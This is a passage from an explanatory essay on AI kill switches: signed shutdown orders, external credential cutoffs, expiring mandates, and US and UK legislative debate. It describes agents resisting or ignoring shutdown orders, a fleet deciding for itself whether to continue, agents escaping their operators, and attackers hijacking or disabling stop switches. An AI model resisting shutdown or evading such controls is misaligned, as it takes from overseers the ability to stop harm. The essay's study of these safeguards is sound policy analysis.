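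Each test covered a single agent working on software, and the researchers blocked any further commands the agent tried to run. They also didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent its owner from issuing the order. No comparable experiment seems to exist for a group that has just lost its leader and has instructions to recover.

### Can the owner keep a stop that an attacker can't use?

Agents need some way to check that a shutdown order comes from their owner, and a signed order is the obvious one. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A signed order should cover the whole fleet, forbid replacements and require each copy to confirm that it is stopping. If 297 of 300 copies confirm, the company knows it still has to find the other three.

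The shutdown key is a weakness because a thief could use it to stop the fleet, and the company can't stop the fleet if it loses the key. Splitting the key among several holders helps with both problems, but the order still has to reach the copies, and an attacker who has cut off some of them may have blocked the only route for delivering it. A model may also ignore an order after verifying it.

Another answer is to put the power to shut agents down outside the fleet. Perez explains that a model's refusal to shut down is only text, which has no effect unless the surrounding program acts on it. That program is ordinary software, so someone can stop it by cancelling its credentials or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that blocks an agent's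 credentials and can halt anything from a single request to a whole company account.

But whoever controls one of these switches can usually stop only part of the fleet. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that a company that neither developed nor owns the AI may control the switch. They recommend finding the least disruptive measure that would end the incident, which requires knowing where the incident is coming from. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once.

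Attackers can also target external switches. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. Perez writes that they discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker who gained control of the freight company's stop switch could use it to turn off the company's defences, or disable it so that the company could not stop its own agents.

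An owner can stop a fleet without delivering an order if the fleet's credentials expire by default and the owner has to renew them every day. According to Scribner, the Center for a New American Security proposed a similar scheme for hardware in 2024, in which AI chips would run only with a valid operating licence. OpenAI has adopted a related rule since the July incident. When its monitoring system raises an alarm about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

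As with any short-lived credential, an attacker can block renewals until the fleet stops. Something outside the fleet has to enforce the deadline, such as a bank that refuses expired credentials. Otherwise, a copy may ignore it. Licensed chips would also need protection against tampering, and the countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would have to agree to build licensing into all of them.

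Developers can also train models to accept being stopped. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the rules for its models added a principle that they should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also says models should use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A fleet that has lost its leader and all contact with its owner is in such a situation, and would have to judge for itself whether the owner wants it to continue.

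The company could combine these methods for its network-defence agents. A signed order would stop them at once. If they ignored it, the cloud host could cut them off, and if that failed too, their mandate would expire after 48 hours without renewal. But the agents would also stop when they shouldn't if an attacker blocked every renewal for two days. The company could prevent this only by letting them run indefinitely without human approval, and then it couldn't rely on the mandate expiring to stop them.

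### The 2026 argument over kill switches

Owners have good reasons to resist making a system easy to shut down. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Perez writes that it didn't fully restore access until 1 July. Companies that depended on either model had to find an alternative or wait almost three weeks. Some owners also rely on a fleet for deterrence, and an opponent who knows that one order will stop it has an incentive to forge that order or force someone to give it.

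The public's case is that the company's agents may harm people outside it if nobody can stop them. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving physical harms or autonomous agents usually lacked the technical ability to stop the system, while cases involving deepfakes, fraud and similar harms usually lacked the legal authority. Of 40 laws and other governance documents Perez examined, only seven contained binding requirements for stopping AI, and none gave a complete account of what to preserve or when the system could restart.

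The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would have to preserve the weights, so a mistaken shutdown would be reversible. Roll Call (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

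The bill would also treat interference with a lawful shutdown as a serious incident in itself. This could cause trouble for an owner whose recovery software restarts agents the government has just stopped, even if nobody intended to disobey.

Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, argues that the June order shows why such a law is necessary, because the government had to use a trade measure that offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", since customers will trust AI more if someone can stop it. That argument is plausible for the freight company's customers, but less so for a military that expects an enemy to try to trigger the shutdown.

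Critics doubt that such a switch would work, or that the right person would control it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks a kill switch won't hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). In September, according to the same report, one Republican senator blocked another's attempt to fast-track a kill-switch bill. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

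Britain had a similar argument. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, reported that members of the House of Lords had called for a "vital safety net". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the government rejected the idea about a week later, on the grounds that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available elsewhere. That is a good objection to a national ban on a model, but it is weaker when the harmful agents are running in a British data centre, because switching them off there would at least stop those copies.

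The American bill has a different gap for distributed actors. It applies to companies that sell access to very expensive AI systems and earn at least $500 million a year from them, so it would cover the freight company's model provider but not the freight company. If the government ordered that provider to shut down its model, the freight company could resume the same campaign on another provider's model within hours. The shutdown is useful if the original model was at fault, but if the danger lies in the plan or the copies' memories, the order also has to bind the freight company.
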